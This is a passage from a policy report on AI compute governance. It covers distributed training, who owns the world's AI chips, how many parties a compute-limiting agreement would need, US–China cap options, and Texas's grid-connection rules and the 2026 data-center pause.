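| A few very large linked sites | Microsoft has built sites for it | Easy, since each site is conspicuous | One developer and a few owners can stop it |
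| Many medium clusters | Unclear, because developers rarely publish the size of each site | Harder, especially below 100 megawatts | One developer can stop it, if the authorities know who that is |
| Volunteers' computers | Startups, with far less compute than frontier developers | Very hard from outside | Hard if no one coordinates the network |

Kryś and colleagues warn that training across several locations makes compute harder to detect. They expect it to help the leading companies get around power limits and extend their lead. They think export controls will remain useful because those companies still need vast numbers of chips.

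Their concern about shutdown applies mainly to networks of volunteers. In a fully decentralized network, the participating computers would coordinate among themselves, and the run would continue if some of them dropped out. An authority would have no obvious person to order to stop the run. No training network was fully decentralized in 2025, though some startups were aiming for it.

Volunteer projects are also small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The biggest active network was about 300 times slower than Fairwater Atlanta. Volunteer projects' compute had grown about 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue,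 because volunteers would have to gather an extraordinary number of chips.

For now, volunteer networks matter more to a low cap than to a high one. Their largest runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to require approval under MIRI's draft but less than a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP cap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study (Rahman, 2026), concludes that developers who deliberately scatter their training could evade rules aimed at large data centers unless governments added countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

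### What linking changes for inspectors

Linking very large sites only slightly weakens the case for monitoring, because the sites remain easy to find. Epoch AI has tracked construction at both Fairwater sites in satellite images, and in late November 2026 it ranked Atlanta fifth in the world by IT power. Even in the scenario with 23 sites, the smallest would have 300 megawatts, thirty times the minimum that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect.

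Splitting a training run across sites makes it harder to measure. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a model across both Fairwater sites and divided the work according to their capacity. Atlanta would perform about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Wisconsin 4.4 × 10^26. Inspectors who checked each site separately against a cap of 10^27 FLOP would find no violation. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole run. MIRI's draft makes this easier by counting chips linked by a fast connection as one cluster.

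With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, linking makes less difference, because either site could exceed it alone within about a week.

Microsoft owns the chips at both sites and could report on them together, which would make monitoring easier. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the billing records cloud companies already keep could support monitoring, but that each company's records cover only its own customers and chips. If OpenAI trained a model across Fairwater and Abilene, inspectors would need records from both Microsoft and Oracle.

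The link between sites could also provide evidence, since updates have to leave the building. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposed network tap that would record encrypted fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a facility, so that auditors could check them later without reading the data. At a site like Fairwater, the tap would have to keep up with an enormous amount of traffic.

A site's power use may become a less reliable sign of AI training. Large training jobs make electricity demand swing up and down, which can destabilize the grid. To protect the grid, Microsoft smooths out these swings with energy storage, limits on the chips' power and extra computing during quiet moments. This smoothing would also make it harder for an inspector to recognize training from its power pattern.

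An authority could stop a joint run by cutting the connection or shutting down either site, since each has to wait for the other's updates. But the developer could then continue more slowly at one site from a saved copy of the model, so a training pause would have to cover both sites. Cutting the power would be simpler in Atlanta than at Abilene, because Microsoft relies on the grid in Atlanta and has no on-site generation there for the AI chips.

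Linked sites are a bigger problem for local construction moratoriums. If one state or utility refuses a multi-gigawatt campus, the developer can build several smaller ones elsewhere and connect them. Epoch AI concludes that such refusals are unlikely to hold back the growth of AI training.

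## Who owns the chips: how many parties an agreement would need

Microsoft owns the chips at both Fairwater sites, and a handful of similar companies own most of the world's other AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A restriction would need to bind many more parties than these five, because the owners of chips are often not the ones who train models on them.

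### From sales figures to owners

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then divides them among the buyers. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Most of the work is in dividing up Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia has many more customers.

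Take Microsoft. Financial analysts estimated that it provided about 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue through 2024. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought nothing else from Nvidia. That puts Microsoft's share of data center sales at 21 to 22 percent. Microsoft also gets more chips for its money, because hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less than other customers. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, then:

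chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

A hyperscaler with half the market and a 10 percent discount gets about 6 percent more chips per dollar than it would at the average price.

Epoch AI then adjusts the shares to fit other evidence, such as Nvidia's statement that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI also checks the shares against capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13 percent.

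Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave is probably among the best. CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips, and it publishes its power capacity every quarter. Epoch estimates that it had 781,000 H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025. Multiplying CoreWeave's published power capacity by Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power gives 734,000, only 6 percent less.

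Most other estimates are rougher. Most of the 90 percent intervals for chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Estimates of owners' shares are somewhat more reliable than estimates of totals, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would change the estimates for all its customers in the same direction.

Epoch AI at first counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents. This error largely explains why its first summary put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds.

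Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* aims to identify who controls the chips, without applying strict legal criteria for ownership. It credits Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of the site. Other companies have pledged data centers as collateral for loans. A regulator would have to decide whether such investors and lenders also need to sign an agreement.

### The owners at the end of 2025

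Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table divides them by owner, using Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and for the remaining owners are the remainders after subtracting the others.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 | 34% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
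| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | Just over 1 | Just over 5% |
| Chinese companies, smuggled chips | 0.66 | 3% |
| Everyone else | About 2.7 | 13% |

Google leads because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that TPUs account for almost 4 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents.

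The official Chinese share, just over 5 percent, is smaller than that of any of the four largest hyperscalers. It leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median estimate of about a third of all Chinese compute. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice US export rules generally allow. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in another Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds for similar reasons.

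These shares are a year old. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and newer sales figures suggest that the shares have changed since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about half as much as Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. But Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs for itself in 2026, so some of this new capacity may not belong to Google.

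### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had available in December 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
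| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. By these estimates, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating compute. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half.

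The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million but 51 percent of 12 million. The 51 percent figure is probably too high, since a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer chips running. The other half or more of the world's compute went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators, scientific models and the systems that choose posts and ads on social media.

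Frontier training takes up a far smaller share of the world's compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). If final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of its R&D compute, as Epoch AI has estimated, those runs used less than 2 percent of the world's compute.

A rule aimed at developers would therefore reach the people who plan the largest runs, but it would not cover most chips. About 10 million operating H100-equivalents would remain with everyone else, enough in principle for a hundred simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, each taking about twelve days. Much of this compute is in use or scattered, but a new developer could rent some of it. The rule would have to cover anyone who trains above the limit, because a list of five developers would soon be out of date. The list also omits Chinese developers, because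 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* so far covers only American ones.

A rule that applied to chip owners would cover newcomers that rent from a hyperscaler, including some Chinese ones such as ByteDance, an Oracle customer. But an owner may not know what its tenant trains, as at Stargate, and Google, Meta and SpaceX would be reporting on their own developers.

An agreement covering both the owners of the chips and the developers who use them would need nine companies. The owners are the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and the users are OpenAI and Anthropic. They probably control nearly all the compute of the leading American developers. All nine are American, so Congress could bind them without a treaty.

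### How many would have to sign

The table gives the smallest number of parties that could cover 50, 70 and 90 percent of the world's AI compute, based mainly on shares at the end of 2025.

| Parties | Half | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that own chips | 3 | 5 | Probably 20 or more |
| States where the chips are | 1 | 1 | The US, China and several others |
| Companies that design chips | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 |

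Oracle probably has 4 to 5 percent of the world's compute, since it bought 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025 and fewer in earlier years. That leaves about 55 percent for Google, Microsoft and Amazon together, so an agreement covering half of the world's compute would need only those three. The five hyperscalers together barely reach 70 percent, so an agreement covering that much could need a sixth company if the data are slightly off.

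Covering a larger share would require many more parties. Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX brings the total to 78 percent. Adding every Chinese owner, including those with smuggled chips, brings it to about 87 percent, but Epoch AI has no breakdown of Chinese ownership by company. The last 3 points needed to reach 90 percent would have to come from the "Other" category, which consists largely of smaller neoclouds. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, an agreement would also need most of those 15, unless a few large owners elsewhere could make up the difference.

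**States.** Customs records and production data suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The United States alone is therefore just enough to cover 70 percent of that compute. It could cover more by regulating American companies' data centers abroad.

Adding China brings the total to 82 percent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5 percent. Even if every EU member joined, an agreement would need other countries to reach 90 percent. Nvidia's sales hint at which ones. It earned 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects meant to give countries their own computing capacity,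 and it named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers.

A state may also matter to an agreement without having many chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. An agreement that tracked chips would need the cooperation of Malaysia's customs officers.

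**Chip designers.** Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian report on Epoch AI's data. Google's TPUs bring the total to about 80 percent. Huawei has at most a few percent, so the four American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) together easily pass 90 percent, and three of them may be enough to reach that share. These figures leave out smaller chip designers such as Microsoft and Meta.

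Chip designers cannot easily control chips they have already sold, but they can stop selling more, which would quickly limit the world's stock of AI compute. That stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of them added that year. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, buyers would add another 33 million, bringing the total to 53 million. A halt to sales at the start of 2026 would have kept the stock below 40 percent of that level. Like a construction moratorium, however, it would not have stopped very large training runs on existing chips.

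None of these percentages is a safe threshold by itself. At 90 percent coverage, 2 million H100-equivalents would remain outside the agreement. A single developer that gathered them all in one place and ran them at 50 percent utilization could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in six days. In practice these chips are spread among many owners, so the size of the largest cluster outside the agreement matters more than the total.

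### Do small numbers make agreement easier?

The case for optimism is that an agreement is easier to manage with fewer parties. Five parties have ten bilateral relationships, while 30 have 435. In a small group, each member can watch the others, and each is large enough that its own restraint makes a difference, so it has less reason to leave the effort to others. Inspectors also have fewer owners to deal with.

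But concentration gives each large party something close to a veto. If Google refused to sign, all the other owners combined would have only 75 percent of compute. Without the United States, all other countries combined would have 28 percent. Without China, an agreement could reach 90 percent only if every other country joined. An agreement among many small parties would be harder to organize, but it could still work if a few refused to sign.

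The few parties also want different things. Oracle mainly rents out its chips, and OpenAI is its largest cloud customer. Meta has no cloud division and uses many of its chips to recommend posts and ads, which a training cap would not affect. Google competes with Anthropic and also rents chips to it. These companies might all accept a reporting duty, but a limit on training that would suit them all is much harder to imagine. They could also lobby together against any limit more easily than 30 smaller companies could, which is the risk of regulatory capture that Heim and colleagues raised in 2024.

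An agreement between competitors may also be unstable when one of them could gain a lot by breaking it. If four hyperscalers stopped renting chips for training runs above a limit, the fifth could charge frontier developers far more. An agreement among the five could therefore work only if a government enforced it or each company could verify what the others did.

New owners are also changing the group. SpaceX had 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 1.75 million by late November 2026, counting both Colossus sites. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion per year for its share of the two sites, and Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. Because SpaceX now earns money from other developers' demand for compute, it could lose revenue even from a rule that applied only to its competitors.

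AI developers may also come to own chips. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers." Nvidia also reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. The hyperscalers' 71 percent share may therefore be close to its peak, although Google's rising TPU shipments suggest it could still grow.

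Use of compute seems to be getting more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the rest of the industry. In its illustration, two companies that start with 20 percent and grow their compute 33 percent faster than the world total reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. Epoch AI calls this projection naive, and chip production may well slow the companies' growth before then. But if use does keep concentrating, a rule aimed at developers will cover more compute over time, while one aimed at owners may need more signatories.

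The Gulf states are another source of new parties. The Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, including one gigawatt for a cluster called Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data center takes about 22 months to start operating in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The estimate excludes delays from the war in Iran, whose military has threatened the Stargate site.

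In one financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million and moves the United States from second to fifth place among ten countries in expected returns, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If only one country restricted construction, its competitors would therefore become more attractive to investors. The United States has some protection because it can also restrict exports of the chips those competitors need.

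### A freeze or an equal cap

Counting chips by country suggests that an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover most of them. But the two countries' holdings are so unequal that their governments would probably prefer different terms.

If the United States and China both froze their total compute, keeping the chips they have and adding none, the United States would keep a lead of about seven to one. If they instead agreed on an equal limit set at China's current level, the United States would have to switch off about six-sevenths of its chips.

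A training cap is milder than an equal limit on total compute, but it also favors the side with less compute. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, even Huawei's Horinger campus could complete the largest permitted run in about two weeks. American developers could no longer use their larger sites to train larger models. This would reduce their advantage, but they would still have more compute for experiments, additional runs and serving users.

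If each country cares mainly about its position relative to the other, the United States should therefore prefer a freeze and China an equal cap. This would change if both governments came to fear an AI catastrophe more than falling behind. Some American analysts are far from that view. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, for example, want AI development to stay centered in democracies, and they recommend joint safety research and common incident reporting rather than limits on compute.

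China's position also depends on what it expects to happen without an agreement. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much as Nvidia, by the same estimate. If this forecast is right, China's share would keep falling, so a freeze now would be better for China than a freeze later.

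American export policy could reverse this. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that three million exported Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these exports would more than double the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China seems to have had at the end of 2025. If the Chinese government expected these exports, it would have good reason to reject a freeze. The American government could offer some of the chips in exchange for a cap, but it would give up part of its lead.

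The two kinds of agreement also create different reasons to lie about existing chips. Under an equal limit on total compute, each side would want to hide chips, and inspectors would have to search for them. Under a freeze, a country's declared stock would become its permanent allowance, so China would have a reason to declare its smuggled chips and even to exaggerate how many it had. Inspectors can expose an exaggeration by asking to see the chips. But an honest declaration could reveal who supplied the smuggled chips, and Chinese companies might want to protect those suppliers.

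## Texas: grid connection as a limit on compute

Most large data centers take at least some of their electricity from the public grid, and developers need approval from a utility and a grid operator to connect. In August 2026, Texas stopped giving final approval to large data centers while officials audited them. Officials cited the grid, water, public money and the effect on neighbors as their reasons, but not AI training.

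### How a data center gets connected

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid in most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees it. A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a given place and date. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site on it to check that no line or transformer would overload and that the voltage would stay stable. Their study lists the upgrades the site needs, such as a substation or a stronger transmission line. After the developer has committed money and the utility has built the connection, ERCOT gives final approval to energize the site, or switch on its power. Projects still going through these steps make up the queue.

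ERCOT used to study large requests one at a time. ERCOT (2026) explains that each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, so engineers had to repeat them. In June 2026 the commission approved a different process, in which ERCOT studies all eligible projects together and divides the available capacity among them. It calls the first group Batch Zero and sorts the applicants into three classes:

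- Base load keeps the capacity that earlier studies assigned to it.
- Studied load gets all, part or none of the power it asked for, depending on what the grid can support.
- Excluded load has to wait for a later batch.

Developers in Batch Zero were to learn their allocations in spring 2027, and ERCOT planned to publish the list of grid upgrades that fall.

The developer pays for the studies and for the equipment that links its site to the grid. The commission's draft rules of March 2026 would also have required it to post $50,000 per megawatt as security and later pay a non-refundable fee of the same amount, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The final rules dropped that fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data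 center interconnection*. The security for a gigawatt site comes to $50 million, which deters speculators with little capital but hardly matters to a hyperscaler, since it is less than 0.2 percent of what such a site costs to build and equip.

The cost of shared transmission lines is harder to divide, because all customers help pay for them. Texas allocates much of it according to demand during the grid's peaks in four summer months, so a customer that cuts its use then can pay less. The state has ordered the commission to revise the rules by the end of 2026.

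### Senate Bill 6

That order is part of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25 and was enacted in June 2025. The law covers new or expanded sites with a demand above 75 megawatts, and the commission may lower that threshold. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and show that they own, lease or otherwise control the land.

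Applicants for a grid connection must also disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. Sites whose backup generators can cover at least half of their demand must report those generators. The utility passes this information to ERCOT, but the law keeps customer-specific details confidential.

In a grid emergency, once ERCOT has used up nearly all its other options, the law also lets it have utilities tell large customers to switch to backup generators or reduce their demand. For rolling blackouts, a separate provision requires most large sites connected after December 31, 2025 to have equipment installed beforehand that lets the utility curtail them. Many Texas data centers will therefore have something close to an external off switch, although the law provides it only for grid emergencies.

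### 474 gigawatts on paper

Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the demand under study in ERCOT's queue grew from just under 72 gigawatts in late 2024 to over 200 in October 2025. By late July 2026 it had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) gives the grid's record demand as 91 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the demand in the queue.

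Most of these data centers will probably never be built. Developers only had to submit an information form to join the queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, so speculators could reserve a place before they had financing. A developer could also submit several requests and build only one data center. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

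Chip sales support the same conclusion. If filled with the Nvidia GB200 processors that SpaceXAI uses at Colossus 2, 427 gigawatts of data centers would have the computing power of about 350 million H100 chips, more than 17 times the total that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

ERCOT's provisional sorting in September gives a better idea of which projects are serious. The figures come from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*:

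| Class | Projects | Demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The three classes add up to 496.5 gigawatts, more than the reported queue, so the two counts must differ in date or method. Base load is 13 percent of the total, which is still more than three times the facility power of all the data centers Epoch AI was tracking worldwide in late November. However, some of that load belongs to other industries, and much of it would arrive over several years.

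A government that used the queue to forecast computing capacity would therefore greatly overestimate it. Records of a developer's spending, such as equipment orders and construction contracts, are more useful. ERCOT began asking about these during the audit.

### The pause and its gaps

Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the AI industry, became stricter with data centers in the months before the November election. In June 2026 he ordered that they pay for all the electric infrastructure they need. On August 3 he told ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more proceed. He complained that some companies had ignored an earlier state survey of their water and power use.

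ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to energize. ERCOT (2026) counted 17 such sites that had completed every other step and were due to connect by the end of the year. Their combined peak demand over five years was 6,608 megawatts. If all of them were AI data centers with GB200s, they could eventually house about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, over a quarter of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

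The pause left several kinds of sites alone:

- Data centers already connected could keep running.
- Data centers between 25 and 75 megawatts could still connect, though ERCOT included them in the audit. In April there were 157 medium-sized data center and cryptocurrency projects, with a combined demand of 8,766 megawatts.
- Factories and other large users could still connect.
- Projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or with no grid connection at all, probably fell outside the order, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

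The law firm Gibson Dunn stresses in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was not a moratorium on data center development. Companies could keep building but could not run a large new site on grid power. This can hurt an owner more than a construction moratorium, because the owner has already spent the money and the chips lose value while idle. A delay of four and a half months, from Abbott's letter to the commission's December meeting, would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt data center about $200 million at the Carnegie paper's rate of $550 million per year.

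On September 21 Abbott widened the pause by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers. It is unclear how strictly the agency complied. FracTracker and Public Citizen, two advocacy groups, reported that within days the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

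The permit pause ended on November 16, before ERCOT had finished the audit. The governor's office said ERCOT had gathered the information on community impacts, and the agency resumed normal permit reviews. Its first data center permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase. The grid pause seems to have continued. No public notice or order had lifted it as of November 28, according to the National Law Review article.

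### What the audit has found so far

The audit has two parts. In one, ERCOT checks whether each project qualifies for Batch Zero. Developers had declared that they had a customer and a builder and had ordered the necessary equipment. ERCOT can now ask for the contracts and purchase orders and inspect some sites. It can disqualify a project that fails the check or whose developer does not respond.

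The other part covers the effects on the public. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists questions about public subsidies, electricity and on-site generation, water and cooling, effects on neighbors, and who owns and controls the project. It has no questions about the number or type of chips or what they will compute.

The audit was still unfinished on December 3, though 95 percent of the projects had responded by then, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present the findings to the commission a week later. The threat of losing a grid connection was evidently more effective at getting responses than the earlier survey.

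Companies were much less willing to inform the public. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six had indicated they were open to it. ERCOT thought the exact coordinates might be part of the reason, so it offered to publish only each project's county. It does not plan to list the projects that decline.

### The next governor

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, who takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

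Abbott's order shows that a governor can stop new large grid connections with a letter, at least for some months. A similar moratorium under Hinojosa would leave the same gaps unless she also stopped permits for on-site power plants and covered sites below 75 megawatts. A moratorium on construction itself would restrict compute more, but it might require new legislation or a court fight.

Abbott had also said he would work to repeal some of the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers, and members of the new legislature have proposed removing tax breaks. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) reports that the exemptions are expected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028 and 2029, up from $14.6 million in 2014 and 2015. In Texas, at least, the size of the buildout has made politicians in both parties more willing to restrict data centers.

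### From megawatts to chips

A limit on electricity is also a rough limit on compute. An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 50 megawatts supports roughly 38,000 of them. The GB200s at Colossus 2 need about 0.76 kilowatts of server power per H100-equivalent, so the same 50 megawatts supports about 66,000 H100-equivalents. The newer GB300s there need slightly more, about 0.79 kilowatts, so a new generation of chips does not always provide more compute per kilowatt.

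A grid connection must also power cooling and networking and cover electrical losses. With Epoch AI's usual factors for these, a site needs about 2.0 kilowatts of facility power per H100, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent with GB200s. A 50-megawatt connection supports only about 25,000 H100s, or 42,000 H100-equivalents with GB200s.

The table applies this to the sizes that matter in Texas. The last two columns assume 8-bit arithmetic, 50 percent utilization and a single run that uses every chip.

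| Grid connection | Significance | H100s | H100-equivalents with GB200s | Days to 10^26 FLOP with H100s | Days with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | Smallest site in the audit | 12,000 | 21,000 | 95 | 56 |
| 50 MW | Example above | 25,000 | 42,000 | 48 | 28 |
| 75 MW | Threshold in Senate Bill 6 | 37,000 | 62,000 | 32 | 19 |
| 1,000 MW | A gigawatt site | 491,000 | 831,000 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

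A data center just under the 75-megawatt threshold in Senate Bill 6 could complete a training run of recent frontier size in about three weeks. Texas chose that threshold because larger sites significantly affect the transmission grid. A threshold meant to cover frontier training would have to be much lower, and would then also cover many ordinary data centers.

It would also have to keep falling. If capacity per megawatt continued to grow by about 40 percent per year, a fixed limit of 50 megawatts would loosen like this:

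| Years from now | H100-equivalents on 50 MW | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Limit that would hold compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 28 | 50 MW |
| 1 | 58,000 | 20 | 36 MW |
| 2 | 81,000 | 14 | 26 MW |
| 3 | 114,000 | 10 | 18 MW |

With algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI uses, the same connection would support about 74 times as much effective compute after three years. Regulators could tighten the limit each year, but owners who had built 50-megawatt data centers would resist shrinking them.

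A developer could also get around a megawatt limit by linking several sites that each stay below it, or by renting chips in another state.

### Power without the grid

The easiest way around a grid limit is to generate power on site. ERCOT confirms that facilities with no grid connection generally fall outside its process, although they may have to register with the commission. Several Stargate sites have their own gas plants, and Kern describes a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. Two days after Abbott's order, lawyers were pointing out that such projects might be exempt. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT.

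Whether generating power on site saves money depends on how long the developer would otherwise wait for a grid connection. Crusoe's costs at Abilene, including the gas plants, were about $9 billion per gigawatt more than a data center usually costs without its chips. At the Carnegie paper's rate, a year's delay costs a gigawatt site about $5.5 billion. On-site generation would therefore pay for itself if it saved about 20 months, or somewhat less because grid power also costs money. A queue of several years or a moratorium with no end date would justify the switch, but a pause of a few months would not, and a developer could hardly order and install turbines in that time anyway.

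Under Texas's Batch Zero rules, a site with its own generators can ask for a smaller grid connection and may get it more easily. A site that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, reduce its consumption when local lines are full can connect before all the upgrades are finished. Training may suit this second arrangement better than serving users, because a developer can save a run and resume it later, though idle chips are expensive.

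Building a data center next to an existing power plant is a less reliable way to avoid grid connection limits. Senate Bill 6 requires ERCOT to study these arrangements if the plant already serves the grid. The Public Utility Commission can then reject the arrangement or require the plant to supply the public in an emergency. If the commission does not decide within 60 days of receiving the study, the arrangement counts as approved.

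Gas plants need air permits, so the environmental agency can stop some projects that ERCOT cannot. For eight weeks in the fall, Texas restricted both grid connections and gas plants, at least on paper. A state that wanted to limit total compute would have to keep both restrictions in place, and its neighbors could still offer developers land and gas.

### Federal pressure to connect faster

Federal policy was moving in the opposite direction. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. FERC said this would bring "speed-to-power" in support of innovation and national security, while protecting ratepayers. The order does not cover ERCOT because the Texas grid is largely separate from other states' grids and mostly outside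 FERC's authority.

FERC's orders make only a preliminary finding that the operators' existing rules may be unjust and unreasonable. They do not by themselves change any operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. FERC first gave the operators 60 days to respond and later extended the deadline to mid-November. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), analysts say this approach protects FERC for now from lawsuits over how far its authority reaches.

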